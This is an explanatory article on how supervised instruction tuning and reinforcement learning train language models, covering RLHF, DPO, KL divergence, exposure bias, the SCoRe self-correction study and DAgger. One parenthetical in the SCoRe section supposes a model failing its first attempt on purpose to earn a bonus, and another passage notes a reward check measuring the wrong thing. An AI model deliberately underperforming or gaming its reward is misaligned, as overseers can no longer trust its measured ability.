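# Reinforcement learning and supervised instruction tuning for language models, and when interactive feedback helps

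## What do supervised tuning and reinforcement learning each train a model to do?

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers train it in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters on a very large body of text so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Most post-training takes one of two forms. In supervised tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce responses that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

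Post-training exists because a pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering people. For example, a freshly pretrained model asked for the capital of France may respond by asking for the capital of Germany, then of Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in the pretraining text (Verma, 2026, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*). This is a valid continuation, but it doesn't answer the question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, makes the general point that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

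### Training on someone else's response

The data for SFT are prompts paired with responses. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy, which is the RL word for anything that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and SFT minimises minus the logarithm of that product:

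$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the response up to the token in question. Take a three-token response to which the model currently gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. In natural logarithms the three terms come to 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, so the loss is about 5.4 and most of it comes from the last token. That token also gets the biggest push from the update.

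This is the pretraining loss applied to different data. In every term, the "text so far" is the demonstrator's, so the model learns to predict the fifth token after the demonstrator's first four, never after four of its own. Once people start using the model, it has to continue from tokens it generated itself.

The data can be fairly small. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

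### Training on the model's own answers

RL starts from the prompt alone. The model samples an answer, a scorer returns a number $r(x, y)$ for it, and the aim is to raise the average score $J$ of the answers that the model writes. The standard way to do this is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \big(r(x,y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

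Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* interprets the formula as a product of two factors. The sum on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes this answer more likely. The bracket before it is a number that measures how good the answer was. If that number is negative, the update goes in the opposite direction and makes the answer less likely. The scorer can be a black box because the derivation uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which requires a gradient only for the policy. The score can therefore come from a unit test that returns 0 or 1.

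The term $b$ is the baseline, usually an average of recent scores. Subtracting it reduces the noise in the gradient estimate, which is otherwise severe when most scores are 0 or 1, and doesn't change the expected gradient. The policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy's own samples is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by a constant.

For example, suppose the model writes eight answers to one question, and two are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the mean, which is +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The eight weights sum to zero, since 2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25. The update raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones.

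(Strictly, an answer's own score should not enter its own baseline. Leaving it out gives weights of +0.86 and −0.29, which are the same numbers multiplied by 8/7, so in practice it hardly matters. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this kind of training, also divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores, which turns the weights into about +1.73 and −0.58. Lambert points out a side effect: questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong have a small standard deviation and so count for more.)

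In the example, every token in an answer carries the same weight, so when five correct steps are followed by an arithmetic slip, training makes the correct steps less likely as well as the slip. Only averaging over many samples reveals which step was at fault. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Verma gives this as the reason to run SFT first, since RL can improve the model only when some attempts are better than others.

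The policy gradient becomes the SFT update if we replace the model's sample with the demonstrator's response and set the weight to 1. Both methods raise or lower $\log \pi_\theta$ of some text. They differ in two separate ways, in who wrote the text and in where the weight comes from.

### Where the score comes from

A program can score answers to arithmetic problems, but it can't score a response to "write a kind letter to my landlord", and asking a person to score every sample during training would be slow and expensive. Developers usually solve this by training a second model, called a reward model, on comparisons that people have made between pairs of answers. The reward model gives any answer $y$ a single score, $r(y)$. Its training assumes that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so if $y_1$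 scores one point higher than $y_2$, about 73% of raters would choose $y_1$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is RL in which a reward model trained on human comparisons scores the model's responses. Ouyang and colleagues did this in three steps: they ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations, trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and then ran RL on about 31,000 prompts, using only the reward model for scoring. The RL step usually includes a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, partly because the reward model is only accurate on the kind of text that raters compared.

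Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons and drops both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best policy for the penalised RLHF objective has a known form, so one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and so cancels when two answers to it are compared, the reward of an answer is $s_\theta(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. An answer scores well, in other words, if the policy has become more likely to write it than the starting model was. What remains is the reward model's own loss over a fixed set of pairs, with $y_w$ the answer that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

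$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) \big)$$

A verifiable reward is a score from a mechanical check, such as a unit test on code or a match with the known answer to an arithmetic problem. According to the introduction to Lambert's textbook, the name comes from work on the Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek R1 made the method popular. Flattery doesn't raise the score, but the check may measure the wrong thing. Verma describes a run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

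### KL divergence and its two directions

The penalty for drifting in RLHF is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If $P$ is the teacher's distribution and $Q$ is the student's, $\text{KL}(P \| Q)$ is the forward divergence and $\text{KL}(Q \| P)$ is the reverse.

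Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, and one bad answer, C. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One student spreads its probability across the answers, while the other concentrates it on A.

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Spread-out student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Settled student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

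Forward KL ranks the spread-out student first even though 40% of its answers are bad, while reverse KL ranks the settled student first even though it almost never gives one of the good answers. The rankings differ because of the factor in front of each logarithm. Forward KL weights each outcome by how often the teacher produces it, so producing B too rarely adds a lot to the divergence and producing C too often adds almost nothing. Reverse KL weights each outcome by how often the student produces it, so the penalty comes from the bad answers the student actually gives. PKU ML Agent Group's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains that forward KL trains the student to cover everything the teacher might say, while reverse KL trains it to keep to what the teacher says most. The difference matters only when the student can't match the teacher exactly, because a student that can match it can bring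 both divergences to zero.

SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from demonstrator to model, since its loss, averaged over many demonstrations, equals that divergence plus a constant. RL with the usual penalty maximises reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. This is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence to a target distribution, which is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. The idea that SFT spreads a model out and RL narrows it is therefore partly true, but it describes what each loss favours when the model does not match its target exactly, and it does not establish which method produces a better model.

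### Whose text, and what signal

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, splits the choice between RL and SFT into two questions: where the training text comes from, and what kind of signal is attached to it. Either can be changed independently of the other. Training is on-policy if the current model has just written the text, and off-policy if the text came from anywhere else, including an older version of the same model. The signal can be a token to copy, a preference, a score, or a teacher's probabilities.

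| Method | Whose text | What the signal is | How often it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Someone else's: a person's or another model's | The token that the demonstrator wrote next | Every token |
| Offline DPO | A fixed set of answers, usually from an earlier version of the model | Which of two answers a rater preferred | Once per pair |
| DAgger | The learner's own attempts | What the teacher would have done at that point | Every step |
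| On-policy distillation | The current model's | The probability that a teacher model gives to each token | Every token |
| RL, with a reward model or a verifiable reward | The current model's | A score | Usually once per answer |

DAgger, an older method from robotics and game-playing, and on-policy distillation both train on the learner's own attempts, as RL does, and give guidance at every step, as SFT does. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns only who won. SFT on a strong model's answers is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but rarely gets into the positions a novice does. Grading each of the novice's own moves avoids both problems, as long as someone is available to grade them. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo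 and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation in post-training.

DPO fits the table less neatly than the other rows. Rafailov and colleagues start with pairs of answers from the SFT model, so the text is more or less the model's own at the first update, but it matches the model's output less closely as the model changes. The same loss becomes on-policy if the pairs come from the current model and are newly judged. RLHF also relies on older data. The policy writes new answers at every step, but the reward model that scores them learned from raters' earlier comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues collected most of these comparisons on answers from the supervised models.

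A direct comparison of SFT and RL varies both the source of the training text and the kind of training signal. If RL performs better, the reason may be the score, or it may be that the model trained on its own outputs, in which case DAgger or distillation might have worked as well.

Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, uses "RL" for any training in which an external function scores the model's answers, whatever the algorithm, though he notes that many researchers use the term more narrowly. He describes two difficulties with RL. The model generates many tokens but gets only one weak signal at the end, which doesn't show which parts were good. Somebody also has to supply the score, and in 2023 that mostly meant paying people to read answers, which was slow. SFT has neither problem, and Goldberg says it works very well in practice. He reasonably asks why anyone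 would use RL, which is harder, if people can write good answers and train a model to imitate them. He came to think RL was necessary, for reasons to do with wrong answers and with facts the model lacks.

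## Does imitation leave a model unable to recover from its own mistakes?

In SFT the model only continues the demonstrator's text, and a competent demonstrator rarely makes mistakes, so the training data contain few examples of what to do after one. People often give this as the reason imitation isn't enough. The argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from a teacher's recorded behaviour. Researchers in that field call supervised training on a fixed set of demonstrations behaviour cloning, and SFT is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions.

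### How one slip can cost the rest of the attempt

Supervised learning assumes that the situations in training and in use come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption fails when the learner's actions determine what it sees next. One of their test problems was a kart-racing game with a human teacher. A good driver stays near the middle of the track, so recordings of the driver probably include a lot of driving down the middle and very little steering back from the verge. A learner that copies the driver almost perfectly will still reach the verge sooner or later, and it will have few examples of how to recover.

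Let $H$ be the horizon, the number of successive decisions in one attempt, and let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate per decision, measured in the teacher's situations. Until its first mistake, the learner is in situations the teacher would also have reached, so $\epsilon$ applies. After the mistake, it may be in situations the teacher never reached, where $\epsilon$ doesn't measure its error rate, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. So each of the $H$ steps has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of starting a run of errors, and each run lasts at most $H$ steps. The expected number of steps in error is therefore at most about $\epsilon H^2$, compared with $\epsilon H$ if the learner always recovered at once.

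For example, take $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$. A learner that never recovers is in error at step $t$ with probability $1 - 0.999^t$, so on average it spends 4.9 of the 100 steps in error. A learner that recovers immediately spends an average of 0.1 steps in error.

| Steps in the attempt | Chance of at least one slip | Steps in error, if it recovers at once | Steps in error, if it never recovers |
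|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.0 | 368 |

Both learners slip equally often, and both would score 99.9% on held-out demonstrations. Doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps doubles the cost for one of them and nearly quadruples it for the other. (The growth slows down by 1,000 steps because a learner can't be wrong more than all of the time.)

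$\epsilon H^2$ is an upper bound, and a learner that recovers well from its mistakes stays further below it. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several episodes in which control passes gradually from the teacher to the learner. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, in which the teacher labels the situations that the learner has reached.

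### The same argument for text

Language models train on text written by people but generate by continuing their own, a mismatch called exposure bias. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) relate this to imitation learning in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. The environment only appends the chosen token, and the next-token prediction loss is a behaviour-cloning loss, up to a constant. The imitation-learning bounds therefore apply, and the error accumulated over a text of length $H$ lies between $\epsilon H$ and $\epsilon H^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the average KL divergence between the true next-token distribution and the model's, measured on real text.

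Gwern's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, a write-up of experiments from the winter of 2019 to 2020, is an early description of this problem. A network trained on likelihood "has never seen its own completions", Gwern wrote, so if sampling goes a little wrong the output may "explode", and training includes no step for finding such blind spots. Gwern then tried RL with a reward model on GPT-2 models that wrote music and poetry. With about 7,400 ratings, the RL-tuned samples seemed less repetitive, but they won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. Gwern suspected that there were too few ratings. The result is weak evidence either way, though it does show that RL isn't guaranteed to fix the problem even if Gwern's explanation of it is right.

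Scheduled sampling, a method from 2015, tries to fix exposure bias with less effort. During training, it replaces some tokens of the reference text with the model's own predictions, and replaces more of them as training goes on, so the model gets used to seeing its own output. But the targets still come from the reference, even when the text before them has changed. Suppose the reference is "She was born in Paris in 1920" and the model puts "1920" where "Paris" should be. The next two targets are still "in" and "1920", so the model learns to continue "She was born in 1920" with "in 1920". A teacher who looked at the altered sentence would have suggested a different continuation, such as "in Paris".

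### How large is exposure bias in practice?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, doubted that the problem was serious. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue both real passages and passages it had written itself. If errors build up, the model should write worse after its own passages than after real ones, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer.

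Continuations of real passages and of the model's own passages differed by about 1% on automatic measures of quality and diversity, and the gap didn't widen noticeably as the passages grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Trials with passages of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters scored the quality of the continuations from 0 to 5, averaging 3.61 after real 60-token passages and 3.59 after the model's own. The gap in their ratings of how well the continuation fitted the passage was larger, at 0.13 points, but it was already 0.12 with 20-token passages.

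He et al. also deliberately damaged the passages. Shuffling the words of a real passage lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference text, by 6% to 10%. The damage faded as the model kept writing. They call this self-recovery, the opposite of what the worst case assumes.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-2. They gave the model 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article and had it continue the text to a length of up to 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on those articles, stood in for the true distribution. The accumulated error grew nearly with the square of the length. They also measured excess error, which is the error beyond what the model would have made if it had done as well on its own text as on real text. The excess was 61% when the model always chose the most likely token, 39% when it sampled from its own probabilities, and 25% when the sampling was somewhat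 more random.

These percentages are far below the worst case. An excess of 61% puts the total error at 1.6 times the floor of $\epsilon H$, while the ceiling of $\epsilon H^2$ would be hundreds of times the floor for texts of this length. So the error grows faster than linearly, but the part that grows with the square of the length starts out very small.

The decoding method also affects how to interpret the result. A model that always takes the most likely token is prone to loops, and one of the GPT-2 completions repeats the same sentence about a blockade being broken on 23 December. Arora and colleagues argue that this must be exposure bias, because changing the decoding method doesn't change the model's error on real text. But SFT fits the model's probabilities to the data, and always taking the most likely token doesn't sample from those probabilities. The 39% for plain sampling therefore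 seems the fairer figure. The referee is also a GPT-2, and its predictions of what should follow a badly derailed text may be unreliable.

The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Using shorter passages, He and colleagues assessed the quality of the next 20 tokens. Arora and colleagues summed token-level divergences over much longer texts. They also showed that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's fit to held-out text, has a correlation of 0.9997 with the per-step error on real text but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. Similarly, scores on held-out demonstrations don't distinguish the two learners in the table above.

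Neither experiment involved a task with a right answer. A model continuing a Wikipedia article can get a name wrong and still write a coherent article about the wrong person, and a rater may never notice. But in a calculation, a wrong sign in the third line will make the answer wrong, even if every later line is fluent and consistent with it. A model can therefore be very good at returning to fluent text after a mistake but bad at correcting the mistake.

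### Why the loss need not grow with length

There is also a theoretical reply to the $\epsilon H^2$ argument. He and colleagues note that minimising the SFT loss brings the distribution of whole texts the model writes closer to the distribution of the data. A model that matched the data exactly would have no exposure bias, even if it had never trained on its own text, so the interesting case is a model that matches the data closely but not exactly.

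Suppose first that the teacher is deterministic, so that it always gives the same response to a given prompt. Let $K$ be the SFT loss summed over that response. The model writes exactly the same response with probability $e^{-K}$, so it departs from the teacher with probability $1 - e^{-K}$, which is at most $K$. If the total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and $R$, a departure lowers the reward by at most $R$, so the model's expected reward is at most $RK$ below the teacher's. With $K = 0.05$ and one mark for a right answer, the model scores at most 0.05 marks below the teacher on average, whether the response is 100 tokens long or 10,000.

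$K$ can still depend on the response length $H$, because it adds up the loss over every token. If the loss per token stays fixed at $\epsilon$, then $K = \epsilon H$, and setting $R = H$ brings back $\epsilon H^2$. But longer demonstrations also contain more to learn from, so $\epsilon$ need not stay fixed as $H$ grows.

To see how this works, suppose that training chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate models, that each candidate is deterministic too, and that one of them behaves exactly like the teacher. Training picks any candidate that agrees with all $n$ demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the teacher in more than a fraction $p$ of attempts has a chance of at most $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$ of agreeing with all of them. There are $|\Pi|$ candidates, so the chance that any such candidate survives is at most $|\Pi| e^{-pn}$. If we want this chance to be no more than $\delta$,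 we need

$$p = \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, $p$ is about 0.0018. With 99% confidence, the chosen model departs from the teacher in fewer than one attempt in 500. The expected loss is at most $pR$. $H$ doesn't appear in the calculation.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The teacher has to be realizable, meaning that some candidate can represent its behaviour exactly. If none can, for example because the teacher acts on information that the learner doesn't have, more demonstrations won't bring $p$ down to zero.
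- The learner has to use the same parameters at every step. If it learned a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates would be multiplied at every step, and the logarithm would grow in proportion to $H$. Language models do share their parameters across positions.
- The total reward has to stay bounded as attempts get longer. With one score per answer it does. If every step earns its own point, then $R = H$ and the cost grows with the length, though still linearly and not with the square.

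Two responses from the same person to the same prompt will usually differ, so it makes little sense to count departures from a human demonstrator. We can instead compare distributions over whole responses. If $K$ now stands for the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the model's, Pinsker's inequality bounds the loss in expected reward by $R\sqrt{K/2}$. For $K = 0.02$ this gives $0.1R$, compared with $0.02R$ for a deterministic teacher. Halving the bound now requires reducing the divergence to a quarter, which takes more data, but the length of the response still doesn't appear in the bound.

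An interactive method such as DAgger can still do better than this when mistakes are easy to recover from. But under these assumptions, the learner doesn't need DAgger to keep its error from growing with the square of the length.

The formula doesn't give a useful guarantee for real language models. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, whose natural logarithm is about 11 billion. With the roughly 13,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for SFT, the bound on $p$ is about 850,000, which is uninformative because a probability is at most 1. The formula does show that length alone doesn't make imitation fail, but one has to test whether a particular model recovers from its own errors.

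### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran a fairly direct test in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answers a maths problem, is told there might be an error, and answers again. It is told this whether its first answer was right or wrong, so it has to work out which for itself. The researchers had an answer checker during training but not during testing.

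They compared ways of teaching this to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two were supervised and used data from the model itself, not from a person or a stronger model. STaR collects two-attempt transcripts, keeps those in which a wrong first answer became right, and trains on them. Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a right answer to the same problem, as if the second were a correction of the first. They also tried both methods with added pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. Their own method, SCoRe, uses RL. They tested the methods on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

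| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

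When asked to check its work, the base model changes 79 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 23 wrong ones. Pair-SFT prevents most of the changes from right to wrong, but when its training data also includes pairs in which both answers are right, the model learns never to change its answer. SCoRe has the largest gain from the first attempt to the second, at 4.4 points.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the weak results of SFT partly to the mismatch that Ross and Bagnell described. To check, they tested the Pair-SFT model during training on a fixed set of first attempts by the original model and on first attempts it had just written itself. As training went on, its correction rate rose on the original model's attempts but fell on its own.

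The programming results show the same pattern. On a fixed set of faulty programs written by a different model, Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's repair rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, nearly as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But on HumanEval, where each model has to repair its own programs, a second attempt lowered the Pair-SFT model's score by 1.8 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 12.2.

Training on the model's own errors matters, but it wasn't enough. Kumar and colleagues also ran plain RL over two attempts, rewarding the second. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. On the training problems, this gets as much reward as learning to correct mistakes, so the reward doesn't favour correction, even though it is the more useful habit.

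SCoRe deals with this in two stages. In the first, training rewards the second attempt while a KL penalty holds the first attempt close to the base model's, so the model can't escape by getting the answer right first time. In the second stage both attempts earn a reward, and the second attempt gets a bonus of $\alpha$ times the change in score. With $\alpha = 2$, say, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus of 2, and spoiling a right answer costs 2. (Added up over both attempts, wrong-then-right would then earn 3 and right-then-right only 2, so a model might in theory gain by failing on purpose first. It doesn't seem to have happened, since accuracy on the first attempt was 60.0% with the bonus and without it.)

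Most of SCoRe's improvement on MATH comes from spoiling fewer right answers. With SCoRe, a second attempt raises accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points come from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. Pair-SFT repairs 27 problems out of 500 and SCoRe repairs 29, although SCoRe has fewer wrong answers left to repair. Ordinary RL on single answers already reaches 61.8% at the first attempt, so self-correction adds 2.6 points. The evidence of self-correction is stronger for code, where the share of problems that went from wrong to right nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

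It's also hard to tell how much of the gain required RL. When Kumar and colleagues replaced RL with STaR in the second stage, accuracy at the second attempt fell from 64.4% to 58.4%. Both methods learn from the model's own attempts, so the drop suggests that the score itself contributes to the gain. But STaR collects attempts in rounds, so some come from an earlier version of the model, and it trains only on the successful ones. A cleaner comparison would use SFT on a teacher's corrections of the current model's latest mistakes. The study didn't test this because it aimed to work without a teacher.

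### Text that cannot be deleted

One might object that none of this training can help much, because a language model can only add tokens. It can't delete a wrong step as a person editing a draft would, so it has to continue with that step still in its context.

Whether this prevents recovery depends on what counts as the answer. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, the model has to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. It multiplies out to 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. In its second attempt, it reduces the factors before multiplying, gets 24, and correctly answers 3. The mistake stays in the transcript, but only the last answer counts, so the model can recover by writing a new answer without deleting the old one.

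Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 make more use of this. Before answering, they write out long working that can include a wrong step, a remark that something is off, and another try. If the final answer leaves out the wrong step, the reader loses only time. So when only the final answer matters, the inability to delete is not much of an obstacle. It is still an obstacle for a model that has to say "yes" or "no" before explaining, and for an agent that sent an email by mistake.

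Reasoning models don't prove that a model needs RL to learn to revise its own work, because SFT can also train on worked solutions that contain a mistake and its correction. Kumar and colleagues trained supervised models on many such examples. The models learned to correct the mistakes in the examples but were much less successful at correcting their own.

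## How does DAgger let a model learn from its own attempts?

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, teaches a learner to recover by letting it make mistakes and having a teacher show what to do about them. It uses ordinary supervised training. Unlike behaviour cloning, which needs only recordings of the teacher, DAgger needs a teacher who is still available and can say what to do in situations that nobody planned.

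### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues start with an empty dataset and repeat these steps for $N$ rounds:

1. Choose $\beta_i$, the probability that the teacher controls any one step in round $i$. It is usually 1 in the first round, so the teacher does everything.
2. Run one or more attempts. At each step the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the current learner acts.
3. Label every situation that came up with the action the teacher would take there, whoever was in control.
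4. Add the labelled situations to the dataset, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new learner on the whole dataset.

After the last round, keep the learner that did best in validation.

In step 3, the teacher's label goes into the dataset but doesn't change the attempt. If the learner is steering a kart towards the edge of the track, the kart keeps heading that way. The teacher then labels a situation slightly closer to the edge, which a good driver would never have reached. Keeping the old data also matters, because a learner trained only on the latest round might fix its latest mistake but forget how to take the first corner.

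The mixing in step 2 is optional. In the simplest version, the teacher controls the first round and the learner controls the rest. A more gradual handover can help when the early learners are so bad that they reach situations no later learner will. The guarantee requires only that the average of $\beta_i$ over all rounds goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof treats training as a repeated prediction game. In each round, a player commits to a policy, then sees that round's loss function and incurs the loss. The player's regret is their average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm brings this difference to zero as the rounds go on, even if an opponent chooses the loss functions.

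Ross and colleagues let the learner choose them, in effect. The loss function $\ell_i$ for round $i$ measures how much a policy disagrees with the teacher in the situations that learner $\pi_i$ reached. So $\ell_i(\pi_i)$, the loss that learner $i$ pays, is its error in situations it caused itself. If we ignore the mixing, the no-regret property gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi_i) \le \epsilon_N + \gamma_N,$$

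where $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy on all the data and $\gamma_N$ is the regret. The left side is an average over the learners, so at least one of them does no worse than that. For example, if some policy can match the teacher on 99% of the collected situations and the regret is down to 0.5%, then at least one learner disagrees with the teacher in at most 1.5% of the situations it gets itself into. Behaviour cloning offers no such figure, because it controls the error only in the teacher's situations.

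Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. This condition holds for the simple linear learners in the original kart experiment. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that DAgger will work for language models, though it is still a reason to try it.

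The other half of the argument concerns how much a disagreement costs. Let $\mu$ be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the attempt. This is the recoverability parameter, and it is small when mistakes are easy to put right. Now imagine that the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the teacher controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the outcome only if the two disagree at that step, and then it adds at most $\mu$ to the cost. Going from no learner steps to all $H$ of them therefore gives

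$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu H \epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $\epsilon$ is the learner's rate of disagreement in its own situations. In the worst case one mistake spoils all the remaining steps, so $\mu = H$ and the bound is again $\epsilon H^2$. If the teacher can get back on course in three steps, $\mu$ is about 3 and the bound grows linearly with the length.

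Suppose an agent works for 40 turns, scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and disagrees with its teacher on 2% of turns. If a wrong turn lowers the teacher's chance of still succeeding by at most 10 percentage points ($\mu = 0.1$), the agent's success rate is at most 40 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.08 below the teacher's. DAgger can't train a model to recover from a mistake that can't be undone. If a wrong turn can delete the only copy of a file, for example, $\mu$ may be 1, and the resulting bound of 0.8 is nearly useless.

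### Karts, Mario and handwriting

In the kart-racing game, a person steered around a track that floats in space, so karts can fall off. The learner computed a steering angle as a linear function of the pixels in a small image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Training on more laps of the person's driving didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Ross and Bagnell's earlier method of gradual handover still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

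For Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the demonstrations had no examples of standing right against one. The cloned player often got stuck in that position. With DAgger, it learned to get free and travelled an average of 2,980 units through stages about 4,250 units long.

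When $\beta_i$ halved each round, the distance rose slightly, to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that, without mixing, the early data fills with near-copies of one situation when Mario gets stuck, while an occasional action from the teacher frees him to reach others. Learning was much slower when $\beta_i$ fell by only a tenth each round, which kept the teacher in control for longer. Even the best learner covered only about 70% of the stage, perhaps partly because the planner used information the learner couldn't see.

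The handwriting task is closer to text. A program reads about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time and uses its guess at the previous letter to help identify the next. It got 82% of letters right without using the previous letter, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small because an earlier mistake affects only a small part of the input.

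This task also needs no extra labeling, because the correct reading of the next image doesn't depend on the program's earlier guesses. In ordinary writing, the right continuation changes with the text before it. Scheduled sampling doesn't account for this, so DAgger for language models needs a teacher that can read what the student wrote.

### What changes for language-model agents

In each turn, a language-model agent writes some reasoning and a command, and a program runs the command and returns the output. In DAgger's terms, the action is a whole turn and the situation is the transcript so far. The teacher is usually a larger model. This setup makes several things harder than in kart racing.

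- Labels are expensive. The teacher has to read the whole transcript and write a complete turn, where the kart driver only moved a joystick.
- A mistake may show up only much later. A bad edit in turn 3 may not cause a failure until a test runs in turn 30, and a teacher consulted in turn 4 may build on the bad edit without noticing it.
- The teacher is often wrong. In one of the experiments below, the teacher solved only 684 of 2,338 training tasks, or 29%.

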